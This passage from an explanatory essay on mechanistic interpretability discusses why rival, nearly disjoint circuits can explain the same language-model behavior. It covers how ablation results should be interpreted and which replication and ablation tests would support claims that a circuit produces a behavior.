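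Chen, Jin and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, very different circuits with nearly the same output must exist. If the connections' contributions are roughly additive, this follows from the number of possible subsets. Thirty connections have about a billion subsets. If the subsets' totals all lie between 0 and 10, and a difference of 0.01 is too small to change an answer, there are only about 1,000 distinguishable totals, so on average about a million subsets produce each one. This explains why searches find rival circuits so easily, but it doesn't show that the model has a million ways of doing the task.

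Rival circuits can also exist within very small groups of neurons. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) studied two-step questions, such as a *Lion King* riddle with the answer "Scar". For each question, Yavuz gave 12 neurons the activations they have on a simpler question about the first step, which for the riddle has the answer "Simba". This made three models prefer the first-step answer on 28 of 32 questions. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. On 17 of the 28 questions, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer.

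This happened on 13 of the 15 questions where the model had only a small preference for the right answer, and on 4 of the other 13, as expected, since a small lead takes fewer neurons to overturn. The neurons' effects were also close to additive, so non-uniqueness can arise without strong interactions, just from asking which neurons are enough to push a score past a threshold.

### What the percentage belongs to

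*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *equivalence class* for a set of explanations that the available experiments can't distinguish. It describes the result of ablating a circuit as an effect of that particular ablation, "not yet a unique localisation". By this definition, the two 100 percent IOI circuits are so far in the same class. Each figure correctly describes how one set of connections performs in one test, but it isn't that circuit's share of the behavior, because the two shares would add up to 200 percent.

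If the circuits in a class share a mechanism, we may be able to attribute the behavior to that mechanism instead. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that in their largest model, only 21 to 27 percent of the connections recurred in all three searches on fresh samples of the same kind of prompt, but the circuits worked almost equally well on one another's prompts. They also started with the connections common to all conditions and added those found only for tokens of a particular frequency. This raised accuracy on other tokens 81 to 97 percent as much as on the tokens used in the search.

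How much accuracy the common part recovers depends on how we define it. In the largest model, the connections that appeared under all five conditions recovered only 14 percent of the circuits' accuracy, while those shared by most of the circuits recovered nearly all of it. When connections are interchangeable, different searches keep different ones, so counting only the connections found every time can exclude them all.

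The results directly support both that the search is unstable and that more than one small circuit is sufficient on its own. They are consistent with the model having several independent routes, but don't establish that it does.

Mahale reports the opposite result for IOI circuits, where the prompts one circuit got right were almost unrelated to the prompts another got right. That study varied the search method and the ablation, while Bayat Makou and colleagues kept both fixed and varied the tokens. The two results are therefore compatible, but they show that circuits with equal average scores aren't necessarily interchangeable. To check whether they are, researchers have to compare the circuits' answers on individual prompts and test each circuit under the other's conditions.

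Training a model to have few connections may help. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* describes compact circuits in such models. These models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* found that circuits for differently worded versions of a task still overlap little in some of these models.

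### Which tests would support the claim

To claim that a circuit produces a behavior, researchers should show that the circuit recovers nearly all of the behavior and that ablating it destroys nearly all of it. The ablation has to include any backups, because a necessary function can look unimportant while backups still perform it, as happened with the name movers. If the behavior disappears only when the backups are ablated too, the claim should be about the whole group.

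Since two nearly disjoint circuits can pass both of these tests, the researchers also need to repeat the search with new prompts, different wordings and another method, and check that the circuits share a mechanism. During these tests, they should keep only the circuit's own connections, not every connection of its components. They also need to ablate the circuit on unrelated tasks, and other tasks' circuits on this one. This would reveal the general-purpose MLP blocks that Li and Subramani found, which looked like a stable mechanism.

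The type of ablation also has to match the claim. Yavuz found 12 neurons in a small Qwen model that seemed to help it answer questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero lowered the logit difference by 27 percent, and by 24 percent on new questions, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. The effects of the 12 neurons were almost perfectly additive. But replacing their activations with those from questions about other capitals changed almost nothing, because the activations were nearly the same on every question. The model needed the neurons, but there was no sign that they carried any information about which city was the answer. The 27 percent is stable and nearly free of interactions, so Lewontin's objection doesn't apply, but it would still be wrong to call it 27 percent of the model's knowledge of capitals.

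Subject-verb agreement is among the more promising cases. Besides the neurons that Arora and colleagues found in Llama, Bayat Makou and colleagues found circuits in five Pythia models that retained about 90 percent or more of the full model's accuracy on average. Removing a circuit reduced accuracy to less than 1 percent, and the connections found under most conditions performed about as well as the complete circuits. These comparisons were between common and rare nouns, not between different tasks, so they do not show whether the circuits are specific to agreement. Even a circuit shown to be specific would account only for choosing between "is" and "are" when another noun separates the subject from the verb, which is a small part of using English grammar.
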